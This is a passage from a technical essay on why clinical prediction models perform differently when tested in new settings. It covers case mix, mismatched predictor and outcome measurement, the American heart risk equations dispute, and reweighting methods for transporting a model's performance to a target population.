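Van Amsterdam illustrates the theorems with simulated patients in a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital. For the prognostic models, he varied the distribution of risks between settings, with an average risk of 9% in screening and 33% in general practice. For the diagnostic models, 20%, 33% and 50% of patients in the three settings had the disease, and their test values averaged one standard deviation higher than those of other patients. He built each kind of model in each setting and tested it in all three. The prognostic models stayed calibrated, but their AUCs changed; with his numbers, the AUC works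 out at about 0.70 in screening and 0.65 in general practice. The diagnostic models had an AUC of about 0.76 in every setting but gave the wrong risks outside the setting they were built in.

The simulation has the assumptions built in, so it can't show whether real patients fit them. To check this, van Amsterdam used a public registry of cardiovascular models. It contained 1,170 validations of 342 models that gave an AUC for both the original study and the new one. He expressed each change in AUC as a share of the original margin above 0.5, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.71 counts as −30%. If his account is right, these changes should vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. The variance was about 8.2 times higher for prognostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

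This evidence is encouraging but limited, because only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models, and they covered 11 models. Researchers may have happened to test those 11 in places much like the original ones, which would also have kept the AUCs steady. The registry had no usable figures on calibration, so it can't be used to test the prediction that prognostic models stay better calibrated.

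Van Amsterdam acknowledges that the theory has limits. Many diagnostic models use both causes and effects of a disease as predictors. A model for heart attacks may use age, which raises the risk, alongside ECG changes, which result from the attack. A disease can also differ between settings. Reviews of diagnostic models find that sensitivity and specificity vary with how common the disease is, which researchers call the spectrum effect. This is probably because specialists see more advanced cases, which are easier to recognise. Prognostic models can also lose calibration when settings differ in something the model leaves out, such as the quality of surgery for EuroSCORE.

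Even so, the theory helps in interpreting validation results. A prognostic model's AUC can be expected to fall in a new place, and a lower AUC alone is no reason to rebuild the model. A marked change in its calibration, however, deserves an explanation. Diagnostic models will probably need recalibrating almost anywhere new. Van Amsterdam also suggests that developers could use only causes or only effects as predictors if they want one performance measure to be dependable. That could mean losing useful predictors, since a chest pain model would have to omit either age or the ECG.

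Van Amsterdam's most surprising claim is that if a model's calibration and discrimination both hold up in a new setting, this proves that the settings were not meaningfully different, so the test was an easy one. He would have more confidence in a model that kept one measure while the other changed. "Proves" is too strong, because he describes an exception in which the risks of two groups of patients shift in ways that cancel out in the AUC. But his suspicion is reasonable, and if both measures hold up in a distant hospital, the first thing to check is whether its patients were much like the original ones.

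### Ovarian tumours in seven countries

Real settings rarely differ in only one respect. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study that tested several models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres but in only 10% at the others. Every model had a higher AUC at the cancer centres (range 0.90 to 0.95) than elsewhere (0.85 to 0.93), although a difference in the proportion of malignant tumours alone should not have changed the AUC.

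The patients also differed in other ways. Among the nine largest centres, average age ranged from 43 to 56 and median tumour size from 49 to 70 mm. Ages varied more at some centres than at others. Even cancer centres within Italy differed. Age is a risk factor for ovarian cancer, not an effect of it, so a model that uses age falls outside the second theorem. The cancers that reach a specialist centre may also be easier to recognise. Still, the range of AUCs moved by only a few hundredths while the proportion of cancers more than doubled, so the theorem was roughly right about discrimination.

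### The American heart risk equations

In November 2013 the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology published the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years from age, sex, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, treatment for high blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. A new guideline recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for people with a risk of at least 7.5%, and recommended that doctors consider them for people with a risk between 5% and 7.5%. About 33 million Americans without cardiovascular disease had a risk of at least 7.5%.

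Within a week, Paul Ridker and Nancy Cook of Harvard Medical School reported that the equations overestimated risk by 75% to 150% in three large studies (O:E ratios of 0.57 to 0.40). Their comment in *The Lancet*, which NATAP's *Questioned* reprints, used data from the Women's Health Study, the Physicians' Health Study and the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative. They also pointed to similar overestimation in two studies that the developers had used for validation. Based on these figures, as many as 40% to 50% of the 33 million might have an actual risk of 7.5% or less.

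*AHA, ACC reaffirm new cardiovascular prevention guidelines, risk calculator* (American Heart Association News, 2019) records the developers' reply at a briefing. Donald Lloyd-Jones said that Ridker and Cook had used "highly selected low-risk groups" who did not represent the US population, and that it would be surprising if the calculator did not overestimate their risk. In other words, he considered the three study populations distant from the target population. David Goff conceded "modest overestimation" in the developers' own two studies, MESA and REGARDS, but attributed it to participants starting statins after their first examination.

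Lloyd-Jones's argument is weaker than it sounds because the equations already account for blood pressure and smoking, so they should predict fewer heart attacks in a group with low blood pressure and few smokers. By the first theorem, equations that are well calibrated for Americans in general should remain so in a healthier group, as long as the group differs only in its predictors. Selection can explain the overestimation only if the volunteers were at lower risk than other people with the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol. That is possible, since the Women's Health Study and the Physicians' Health Study recruited health professionals, who may exercise more or see a doctor sooner. But Cook and Ridker replied in *Response to Comment on the Reports of Over-estimation of ASCVD Risk* (2014) that the other three studies were meant to represent the US population.

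Ridker and Cook had another explanation, that Americans had become healthier since the developers' data were collected. Michael Blaha of Johns Hopkins University took the same view in a *New York Times* report that NATAP also reprints. He said the developers had used data from the 1990s and "the cohorts were from a different era", when more people smoked and heart attacks came earlier in life. The dispute was therefore about whether baseline risk was lower only among the volunteers or in everyone. Ordinary patients could trust their predictions in the first case, but in the second the equations were out of date for the people they were meant for.

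REGARDS was well suited to test this because it had recruited 30,239 adults aged 45 or over from across the United States, by post and telephone, between 2003 and 2007. In 2014 its researchers compared the equations' predictions with five years of outcomes. They separately analysed the people for whom the equations are meant to guide decisions about statins: those without diabetes, with neither very low nor very high LDL cholesterol, and not already taking a statin. For participants aged 65 or over whose records they could link to Medicare, the public insurance scheme, they also counted heart attacks and strokes found in insurance claims.

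| REGARDS participants | Number | O:E ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible participants | 18,498 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Those facing a decision about statins | 10,997 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Those facing a decision, aged 65 or over, with Medicare events added | 3,333 | 1.07 | 0.67 |

Among people facing a decision, the predictions were almost exactly right up to a ten-year risk of 7.5%. Most of the overestimation was in those above 10%, who would qualify for a statin anyway. The researchers concluded that the equations were well calibrated in the population they were designed for. (The lower AUC in the Medicare group is a case-mix effect, since people aged 65 or over are more alike in age.)

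This answer also raised the possibility that the studies had missed some events. In a trial linked to the Women's Health Initiative, adding Medicare claims raised the share of older women with a heart attack from 3.6% to 4.8%. But a third more events would only reduce Ridker and Cook's overestimates from 75–150% to about 30–90%. The REGARDS study also did not check the claims against medical records, had only five years of follow-up, and could not account for statins that people started later.

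Later tests mostly did not support the equations. In MESA, four of five risk scores overestimated risk, and neither drug treatment nor procedures to open blocked arteries could explain the overestimation, according to I.M. Matters (2015), an American College of Physicians newsletter. This counts against Goff's explanation, although the MESA researchers acknowledged that they might have missed some events.

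*Accuracy of the Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk Equation* (Rana, Tabada and colleagues, 2016) then studied 307,591 patients in a large American health care system. They were patients in routine care, not research volunteers, and met the criteria for considering a statin. Among those for whom the equations predicted a five-year risk of 3.75% to 5%, 0.90% had a heart attack or stroke, as did 1.85% of those with a predicted risk of 5% or more. The AUC was a respectable 0.74.

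*Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* reports ten years of follow-up at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, where the equations overestimated risk by 68% in White women and 125% in Black men. Searching the diagnosis codes more broadly for heart attacks reduced the largest overestimate only to 106%, so missed events may explain part of the error, but probably not most of it.

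The equations also overestimated risk in Germany. *Recalibration of the ACC/AHA Risk Score in Two Population-Based German Cohorts* reports overestimation of 37% in one cohort and 66% in the other. Recalibration changed these to an underestimate of 8% and an overestimate of 12%, which suggests that baseline risk was the main problem there. The German figures alone could not have told an American doctor whether the equations overestimated risk in American patients, because Germans may have a different baseline risk. The results from American health systems were much stronger evidence. As Lloyd-Jones argued, health professionals are a poor guide to the size of the error in ordinary patients, but Ridker and Cook were right that the equations overestimated risk in many of the people they were meant for.

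The American Heart Association has since replaced them with the PREVENT equations, which leave out race and add a measure of kidney function. In *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024) built the equations from the records of 3.28 million people in 25 data sets and tested them on 3.33 million people in 21 others. The median AUC was 0.79 for women and 0.76 for men. The median calibration slope, which compares observed and predicted risks across tenths of the population, was 1.03 for women and 0.94 for men. However, the equations fit some American populations noticeably better than others, and in a quarter of the data sets the slope was 0.81 or lower.

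PREVENT has performed better than the 2013 equations in comparisons. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports that PREVENT had better discrimination and calibration for deaths in a sample chosen to represent the US population. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) reports that PREVENT also did better in 361,778 primary care patients, overall and across racial and ethnic groups.

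A new American guideline adopted PREVENT in March 2026. PREVENT's risk estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than those from the old equations, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026). The old estimates were therefore roughly 70% to 100% higher than the new ones, which is fairly close to the error that Ridker and Cook reported in 2013. The guideline also lowered the treatment thresholds. Doctors should now recommend drug treatment from a ten-year risk of 5% and can reasonably offer it from 3%, according to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. About as many Americans have a PREVENT risk of at least 3% as had a risk of at least 5% under the old equations, so the number whom doctors should consider for a statin has hardly changed.

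## What happens when the predictors do not match?

The heart risk equations use blood pressure, and a reading depends on how someone takes it. Research staff often average several readings under standard conditions, while a doctor in a busy clinic has less time and may use a different device. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, give this as one example of a common problem, which is that the same predictor can be measured differently in the data used to develop a model and the data used to test it.

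Predictors may not match because the new records lack one or contain only a rough substitute for it. The laboratory may use a different assay (a method of measuring a substance in a sample) or report results in different units. Hospitals may also code diagnoses differently, take measurements at another stage of the illness, or order a test for other reasons.

When the predictors do not match, researchers have to translate the records they have into the inputs the model expects, so they test the model and the translation together. If the result is poor, either could be the cause, and researchers cannot tell which from the score.

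### An assay that reads high

Suppose a blood marker has a coefficient of 0.05 per unit, and a new hospital's assay reads 10 units higher than the one the developers used. Every patient's predicted log-odds goes up by 0.5. A patient whose predicted risk should be 20% (log-odds −1.39) gets a predicted risk of 29% (log-odds −0.89).

The AUC and the calibration slope do not change, but the O:E ratio gets worse because the model now overestimates risk.

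A hospital that used the original assay and had a lower baseline risk could have records identical to the first hospital's, so no performance measure could distinguish the two.

Whatever the cause, the hospital that ran the test can correct its predictions by subtracting 0.5 from every log-odds, as long as it keeps its assay. But if a hospital with the original assay and the original baseline risk copied that correction, it would predict a risk of 13% instead of 20% for the same patient.

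Errors in units are usually larger. T-MACS expects troponin in nanograms per litre, and gives a patient with a troponin of 50 and "no" for all six yes/no predictors a risk of 42%. A laboratory that reports in micrograms per litre would record the same troponin as 0.05. If nobody converted it, the model would calculate a risk of 0.8%, low enough to send the patient home. Somebody would probably notice an error that large, but could easily miss a shift of 10 units.

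### Missing predictors and incomplete codes

Suppose a yes-or-no predictor with a coefficient of 1.2 is missing from the new records, and the researchers set it to "absent" for everyone. A patient who has it, and whose predicted risk should be 31%, gets 12% instead. Patients who don't have it still get the right prediction. Because the error affects only some patients, it can change how the model ranks patients as well as the average predicted risk.

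Diagnosis codes cause a milder version of this problem when they miss some patients with a condition. For example, 1,000 patients might differ only in whether they have diabetes. The half with diabetes have a 31% risk of the event, and the rest have a 12% risk. The model predicts these risks correctly, and 215 patients have the event.

| | Codes find all diabetes | Codes miss 40% of it | Diabetes not recorded |
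|---|---|---|---|
| Events the model expects | 215 | 177 | 120 |
| O:E ratio | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.79 |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

In the middle column the calibration slope is also too low, at 0.63. The only difference is that the new country's records are less complete, but a researcher could easily conclude that baseline risk is higher there and that diabetes is a weaker risk factor.

Definitions of a predictor can differ even when the records are complete. Luijken and colleagues point out that some researchers define hypertension as an untreated blood pressure of at least 140/90, and others as the use of drugs to treat it. A person with untreated high blood pressure has hypertension under the first definition but not the second.

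Some predictors depend on a doctor's judgement. The Wells score estimates the chance of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and one of its items is whether any other diagnosis is less likely than an embolism. Van Calster and colleagues cite studies that measured agreement between observers using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.50 for that item, and 0.38 and 0.47 for the whole score in two studies. Two doctors can therefore give the same patient different scores, even at the same hospital.

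Clinicians can record different answers even to a question that sounds factual. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which 40 clinicians in 19 hospitals examined 2,407 women with ovarian tumours. The share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% across clinicians. A later survey found that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, and that those with high rates had asked more thoroughly.

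### Noisier and cleaner measurements

A measurement can also be right on average but less precise. The effect is easiest to work out for a linear model with one predictor, Y = a + bX, where Y is a continuous outcome such as blood pressure next year. Suppose the developers measured X precisely, but the new hospital's readings contain random error with the same variance as X itself. In the new data, the slope of Y on the readings is

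b × var(X) / (var(X) + var(error)) = b/2

The slope halves because an unusually high reading is partly due to upward error, so the patient's true value is probably closer to the average. The model still multiplies each reading by b, which puts its predictions twice as far from the average as they should be, so the calibration slope is 0.5. Overfitting also lowers the calibration slope, so a reader might blame the developers for a fault in the new hospital's equipment.

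If the two hospitals are reversed, the model is built on the noisy readings and learns the smaller coefficient, b/2. It is well calibrated wherever readings are equally noisy. With precise readings, its predictions are not extreme enough and the calibration slope is 2, so better measurement makes the calibration worse.

Luijken and colleagues simulated the same effects in logistic regression models. They built each model on 2,000 patients, tested it on another 2,000, and repeated the test 10,000 times for each of 432 scenarios. These are the average results for models with a single predictor:

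| Readings in the new data | AUC in development data | AUC in new data | Calibration slope | Brier score (development → new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.20 → 0.26 |
| Equally noisy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.22 → 0.22 |
| Equally noisy, but all 0.25 units too high | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.22 → 0.22 |
| More precise | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.11 | 0.23 → 0.22 |

In the last row, the model ranked patients better, but its predicted risks were much too close to the average, so many high-risk patients could have fallen below a treatment threshold. Anyone who checked only the AUC and the Brier score would have missed this problem and judged the model a success. In the third row, a constant shift made the model overestimate the odds by about 17% without changing the AUC or the slope.

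The effects were smaller in models with a second predictor that both settings measured the same way. A model with a dozen predictors may therefore still perform well when one predictor is measured noisily, unless that predictor matters much more than the others.

*How variation in predictor measurement affects the discriminative ability and transportability* (Pajouheshnia, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) reached similar conclusions about the AUC, using a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis. One of the model's predictors is D-dimer, a substance whose level in the blood rises when clots break down. Noisier D-dimer measurements lowered the expected AUC, but a constant error did not if it was the same in patients with and without a clot. More complicated differences in measurement changed the AUC in ways that were hard to predict, and could even raise it.

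The AUC can go up when staff measure a predictor more carefully in patients who have the outcome. For example, a doctor might weigh patients they suspect have a disease but ask everyone else for their weight. In one of Luijken and colleagues' simulations, more precise readings only in patients with the outcome raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.73, while less precise readings in those patients lowered it to 0.66.

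### The same patients measured in two ways

Simulations can't show how large these effects are in real patients. Luijken, Wynants and colleagues therefore used three datasets in which each patient had two versions of the same predictor (*Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, 2020). They built a model with one version and tested it with the other in the same patients, so neither case mix nor baseline risk could explain a difference in performance.

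The records came from 5,914 women with ovarian tumours, 19,866 people with bowel cancer who were tested for the inherited mutations that cause Lynch syndrome, and 75 women at an early pregnancy clinic. The last column of the table gives the number by which the predicted odds must be multiplied to be right on average. A number above 1 means the model underestimated risk.

| Predictor | Built with | Tested with | Change in AUC | Calibration slope | Correction to odds |
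|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour diameter | Largest of three | Average of three | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Solid part of tumour | Capped at 50 mm | No cap | −0.01 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Chambers in tumour | 10 or more | 5 or more | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Relatives with bowel cancer | Close and more distant | Close only | −0.01 | 1.05 | 1.51 |
| Pregnancy hormone (hCG) | Blood, first kit | Blood, second kit | +0.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
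| Pregnancy hormone (hCG) | Blood | Urine | −0.08 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pregnancy hormone (hCG) | Urine | Blood | +0.08 | 1.67 | 4.18 |

Some mismatches did almost no harm. The two laboratory kits gave nearly the same readings, and the results with each were similar, though 75 patients are too few to rule out a difference. Mismatches usually worsened calibration more than the AUC. Their effect was larger when the predictor was strongly linked to the outcome or when its two versions agreed less closely.

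The second row shows how easily a translation can go wrong. The original model treats any solid part larger than 50 mm as if it measured 50 mm. Without that rule, the predictions are too high on average and too extreme, even with the same patients, scans and coefficients. The AUC falls by only 0.01, so the error is hard to detect from the AUC.

The model built with blood had a lower AUC and poor calibration when tested with urine, for different reasons. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to about 0.82, close to the 0.81 of a model that Luijken and colleagues both built and tested with urine. The AUC therefore fell because urine is a less informative test, and rebuilding the model for urine would not raise it. Rebuilding would remove the poor calibration, which comes from building the model with one test and using it with another.

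In the last row, better measurement raised the AUC but made the model underestimate the odds of a continuing pregnancy about fourfold. The scaled Brier score, a measure of overall accuracy on which higher is better, also fell, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.72 to +0.17, which does not rule out an improvement. The hormone readings were much higher in urine than in blood, so much of the error probably comes from this shift in level rather than from the precision of the measurements.

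Luijken and colleagues advise clinicians to follow the measurement procedures used in the development and validation data as closely as they can. A hospital that wants to use a better test shouldn't assume that the change is safe, and should expect to recalibrate the model.

### Tests that doctors order for a reason

A study can make a model look better than it is by using predictor values recorded later than those available when the model is needed. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, gives the example of a predictor that some centres record before surgery and others after it. A surgeon who wants to know the risk before operating can use only the earlier value. Values recorded after the operation may already reflect complications, so a study that uses them could report a higher AUC than the model would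 achieve in practice.

Whether a patient has a test result also depends on the doctor. In intensive care, staff record age and heart rate for almost everyone, but they measure lactate, a sign of poor circulation, mainly when they suspect a serious problem. A validation that includes only patients with a lactate result leaves out those whose doctors were less worried.

Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, measured the consequences in 11,362 intensive care stays. Doctors had measured lactate within 24 hours in about half of them. Among these patients, 18.4% died in hospital, compared with 10.3% of the others. Delord built a model from routine data, excluding lactate, on the patients who had a lactate result and applied it to those who didn't. It predicted that 12.3% of them would die, 2 percentage points too many.

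So patients with the same routine data had a higher risk if their doctors had ordered a lactate test. The doctors were probably responding to signs that the model did not include. For example, 78% of the patients with a lactate result were on a ventilator, compared with 44% of those without one.

A common remedy is imputation, which means estimating a missing value from patients who are otherwise similar. Delord shows why it can't help here. Write X for the routine data, Z for lactate and Y for death. For a patient without a lactate result, imputation takes the predicted risk at each possible lactate value and averages these risks according to how common each value is among measured patients with the same X:

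average of P(Y | X, Z, measured) over P(Z | X, measured) = P(Y | X, measured)

With an imputed value, the model predicts the average risk of measured patients with the same routine data, which is too high for a patient who was not measured. In the intensive care data, the model with imputed lactate overestimated mortality by 2.00 percentage points and the model without lactate by 1.95, so imputation did not reduce the error.

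This problem does not always arise when doctors choose whom to test. If they order a test only because of a patient's age, and age is in the model, tested and untested patients of the same age remain comparable. In Delord's simulations, choosing patients by a predictor in the model caused no error, but choosing them by a sign outside it caused an error of about 5 percentage points. Researchers can look for such signs by checking whether anything outside the model, such as being on a ventilator, helps predict who gets the test.

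The same difficulty affects the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which predicts kidney failure in people with chronic kidney disease. Its three-variable version uses age, sex and a routine blood test of kidney function. The four-variable version adds a urine protein level, which doctors measure less consistently and often for a specific reason. Validating the four-variable version in routine records may therefore cover only some of the patients it is meant for.

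Distant validation is difficult because doctors at different hospitals order tests for different reasons. One hospital may measure lactate in nearly everyone and another only in patients who look very ill. Patients at the two hospitals with the same lactate level and routine data could then have different risks, even if both laboratories used the same machine.

### What to do when a predictor is absent

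When researchers lack a predictor and drop its term from the equation, they are in effect setting its value to zero for every patient. For a yes-or-no predictor, this produces the error in the diabetes example. For troponin, it would treat every patient with chest pain as if the test had found no troponin.

Giving everyone the average value is less drastic but still introduces some error. In the diabetes example, this would add half the coefficient to every patient's log-odds. Everyone would get a risk of about 20%, and the model would predict 198 events when there are 215. The total is too low because risk does not rise in a straight line with log-odds. Delord found a similar error, of 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points, when he replaced missing values with an average for similar patients, even when the values were missing purely by chance.

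Proper imputation draws missing values from the whole range of plausible ones. It works well if the predictor was recorded for some patients in the new data and is missing for the others by chance or for reasons that the imputation model accounts for. If it was recorded for none of them, researchers have to estimate its relationship with the other predictors from the development data. They then assume that this relationship is the same in both populations, which is part of what they set out to test.

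When the validation data lack a predictor, researchers can refit the model without it on the development data and test this reduced model. The other coefficients will change, because those of correlated predictors will now include part of the missing predictor's effect. The result is a fair test of the reduced model, which is very useful to a hospital that doesn't record the predictor either, because it could use that model but not the full one. A hospital that does record the predictor learns little from this test about the full model.

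The remaining option is to not validate the model in those data. Riley and colleagues say a validation dataset must at least contain values for all the model's predictors. Testing T-MACS without troponin, for example, would be hard to justify. When the data come from a distant population, skipping the validation is often the most sensible choice, because even a complete dataset would provide only indirect evidence about the target population.

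### When the outcome does not match

A model can also score poorly because the new data define the outcome differently. The Australian and New Zealand study of T-MACS, for example, checked predictions of major cardiac events against heart attacks alone. Even if the model had predicted major cardiac events perfectly, its O:E ratio would have been 0.70. For sepsis, the choice of definition also changed the AUC.

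Delirium, sudden confusion that often affects older patients in hospital, is even harder to define consistently. Van Calster and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies of models that predict it. Some research teams used one of several structured assessments, some relied on ward nurses' observations, and others searched patients' notes afterwards. They also differed in how often they assessed patients, and the reported incidence varied widely as a result. Delirium comes and goes, so a hospital that checks more often will find more of it. A model developed in a hospital that checks rarely would appear to underestimate risk in one that checks often, even if the patients were identical.

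Expert judgements also vary. In another study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in the same 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. The median kappa between pairs of radiologists was 0.59. A model's AUC on those images would depend partly on which radiologist's diagnoses it was compared with.

### Kidney injury and maternal risk

Machine learning models often use many more predictors than a regression equation, which leaves more room for error when translating them. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a model that predicts acute kidney injury from the records of US veterans, most of whom were men. According to the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, Jie Cao and colleagues at the university reconstructed parts of the model, then trained and validated their version to see how well it would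 work in a population with a more even balance of men and women. They found that it worked, but only with some adjustment.

If a reconstructed model does badly, the cause might be the original design, a difference between the reconstruction and the original, how the new hospital records data, or the patients. If it does well, the result supports the general approach but does not show that DeepMind's own model would work with another hospital's records.

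Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, reduced one source of mismatch by testing the kidney injury model they developed across six US health systems using PCORnet, a research network whose members store their records in a common format. They concluded that performance is still likely to fall from one system to another, and they attribute this to differences in risk factors between populations. They may well be right, but a common format doesn't standardize which tests doctors order or why, so some of the apparent difference in risk factors could be a difference in measurement.

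A recent study from Nigeria shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a poor result. Researchers trained a model on Asian data to identify women with high-risk pregnancies, then tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria. The model combines the predictions of several machine learning methods. Yesil (2026), in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*, reports these results:

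| | Internal test | Nigerian hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Average gap between predicted and observed risk | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| Sensitivity at a specificity of 80% | 0.957 | 0.745 |

An AUC of 0.865 would still be respectable for many models, but the calibration is much worse, with predicted risks wrong by an average of 23 percentage points.

To make the test possible, the researchers converted five data sources to a common set of predictors: age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose, body temperature and three measures derived from the circulation data. The columns then have the same names and units, but the values may still mean different things. For example, a glucose reading taken before breakfast is not equivalent to one taken after lunch.

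The model did worst among the third of women with the highest glucose readings, where its AUC was 0.581 and it wrongly flagged two-thirds of those who were not at high risk. A mismatch in how clinics measured glucose could produce this pattern, but so could a real difference in how glucose relates to risk. Some of the fall in AUC is also expected, because women with similar glucose levels are harder to tell apart. The group was so small that the 95% confidence interval for the AUC was wide, from 0.430 to 0.732.

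The choice of training data made a large difference. Models trained on data from the public dataset collections Kaggle and UCI had an AUC of 0.920 in Nigeria, while those trained on data from Mendeley, another public collection, had an AUC of 0.816. Both figures come from Nigerian records, so at least part of the gap must come from differences in the training data, whether in the women, the measurements or the outcome.

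The outcome needs particular scrutiny. *Maternal Health Risk Detection* describes a dataset for models of this kind in which the outcome is a label of high, medium or low risk. The label is someone's assessment of the woman, not a record of whether she or her baby came to harm. If clinicians in two countries use different blood pressure thresholds for "high risk", a model trained in one country will disagree with the labels in the other, even if the women's actual risks are the same. The label may also depend on the blood pressure and glucose readings that the model uses as predictors. A high AUC would then show mainly that the model had learned the clinicians' rule for assigning labels.

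Yesil reports that recalibration and simpler models such as logistic regression preserved performance better than the complex combinations did. Recalibration is reasonable for the three hospitals, whatever caused the drop in performance. The result is a good reason for clinics in other countries to run their own test, but the size of the drop may reflect conversions that those clinics would not use.

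### What a validation report should disclose

Readers can judge a translation only if researchers describe it. For each predictor, a validation report should compare the new data with the development data and give:

- the definition, unit, instrument or assay, and time of measurement;
- the codes that identify each diagnosis, and how many years of records the researchers searched for them;
- the share of patients without a value, and the usual reasons for ordering the test;
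- any substitute, cap, cut-off or imputation.

The outcome needs the same scrutiny, including who assessed it and how often. Riley and colleagues recommend questions from PROBAST, a tool for judging the risk of bias in prediction studies. The questions include whether staff assessed predictors without knowing the outcome, whether those predictors will be available when doctors use the model, and whether the outcome's definition excludes the predictors.

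Comparing the validation data with the development data is not enough, because predictors may be measured differently in the target population than in either dataset. According to the checklist in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, researchers should report whether measurements in the validation data match those where doctors will use the model. They should then pick a predictor whose measurement they expect to differ and estimate how much the difference would matter. For validation in a distant population, this could mean recalculating the results with every reading 10 units lower, or with a stricter definition of diabetes.

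Luijken and colleagues prefer to make the measurements match during data collection rather than correct them statistically afterwards, because a correction can increase the mismatch. When the data already exist, two laboratories can still compare their measurements by splitting blood samples from a few dozen patients and each testing half of every sample. They can then find the 10-unit difference, which nobody could have identified from an AUC or a calibration plot.

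## Can a distant result be adjusted to speak for the target population?

Two hospitals that measure every predictor in the same way can still treat very different patients. Suppose a Manchester hospital reliably recorded its chest pain patients' ages, ECGs and troponin levels but never followed them up, so it doesn't know who had a heart attack. A Brisbane hospital has the outcomes, but its patients are older. The Manchester doctors could try to correct the Brisbane validation result for the difference in age, and for differences in anything else that both hospitals recorded.

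Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, worked out when such a correction is valid. Researchers need predictors and outcomes from the distant population, but only predictors from the target population. Two conditions have to hold:

- Equal risks: patients with the same predictor values have the same risk in both populations. In symbols, P(Y | X, distant) = P(Y | X, target), where X stands for the predictors and Y for the outcome.
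- Overlap: every kind of patient in the target population has some chance of appearing in the distant data. In symbols, P(distant | X) > 0 for every X that occurs in the target population.

The mix of patients can differ between the two populations, and the correction is meant to deal with exactly that.

### Weighting the distant patients

The method counts some distant patients more than others, so that together they resemble the target population. For the Brier score, the formula is

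estimated Brier score in the target = [Σ o(Xᵢ) × (Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ))²] / n

The sum runs over the distant patients. For patient i, Xᵢ is the set of predictor values, Yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and g(Xᵢ) is the model's predicted risk, so (Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ))² is that patient's squared error. The number of patients in the target sample is n. The weight, o(Xᵢ), is the odds that a patient with those predictor values comes from the target sample and not from the distant one:

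o(X) = P(target | X) / P(distant | X)

For example, a model whose only predictor is age group might give every older patient a risk of 30% and every younger patient a risk of 10%.

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Distant patients | 1,600 | 400 |
| Distant patients with the event | 440 (27.5%) | 35 (8.75%) |
| Brier score in the distant data | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Target patients | 600 | 1,400 |
| Weight | 600/1,600 = 0.375 | 1,400/400 = 3.5 |

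In the distant data, 80% of patients are older, so the overall Brier score is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.176. The weighted sum is 0.375 × 1,600 × 0.20 + 3.5 × 400 × 0.08 = 232, and dividing by the 2,000 target patients gives 0.116. Averaging the two groups' scores in the target's proportions, 30% older and 70% younger, gives the same answer. The target sample's size doesn't affect the result, because doubling it doubles both the weights and the divisor.

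The model scores better in the target population because that population has more younger patients, whose outcomes are easier to predict, and not because the model has improved. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a characteristic like age a "prediction error modifier". If the two populations differ in such a characteristic, the uncorrected score will be misleading even when risks are equal.

The adjustment works even if the model's predictions are wrong, and in the example they are all slightly too high. The formula uses the errors the model made in the distant patients. If patients of the same kind have the same risk in both populations, the model will make the same errors on average in target patients of that kind, so the formula only has to correct for the different proportions of each kind.

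Steingrimsson and colleagues checked this by simulating a continuous outcome, for which the mean squared error takes the place of the Brier score. They tested a correct model and one that wrongly treated a curved relationship as a straight line:

| | True error in the target | Uncorrected estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 45.8 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| Wrong model | 66.3 | 34.5 | 66.3 |

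The weights can also help build a model for the target population. When Steingrimsson and colleagues fitted the straight line to weighted data, its error in the target fell from 66.3 to 58.0, because it now fitted best where most target patients were. Weighting made the correct model slightly worse (error 46.2), because that model was already right everywhere and the weights only reduced the effective amount of data.

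### Getting the weights right

Researchers can find the weights by counting when there are only two age groups, but with seven predictors they have to estimate the weights, usually with a logistic regression that predicts which sample each patient came from. That regression has to be at least approximately correct.

Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, simulated what happens when it isn't. The uncorrected Brier score was 12% too low, and weighting left some bias if the regression omitted squared terms that mattered. As a safeguard, they add a second regression, h(X), which estimates the squared error to expect for a patient with predictors X:

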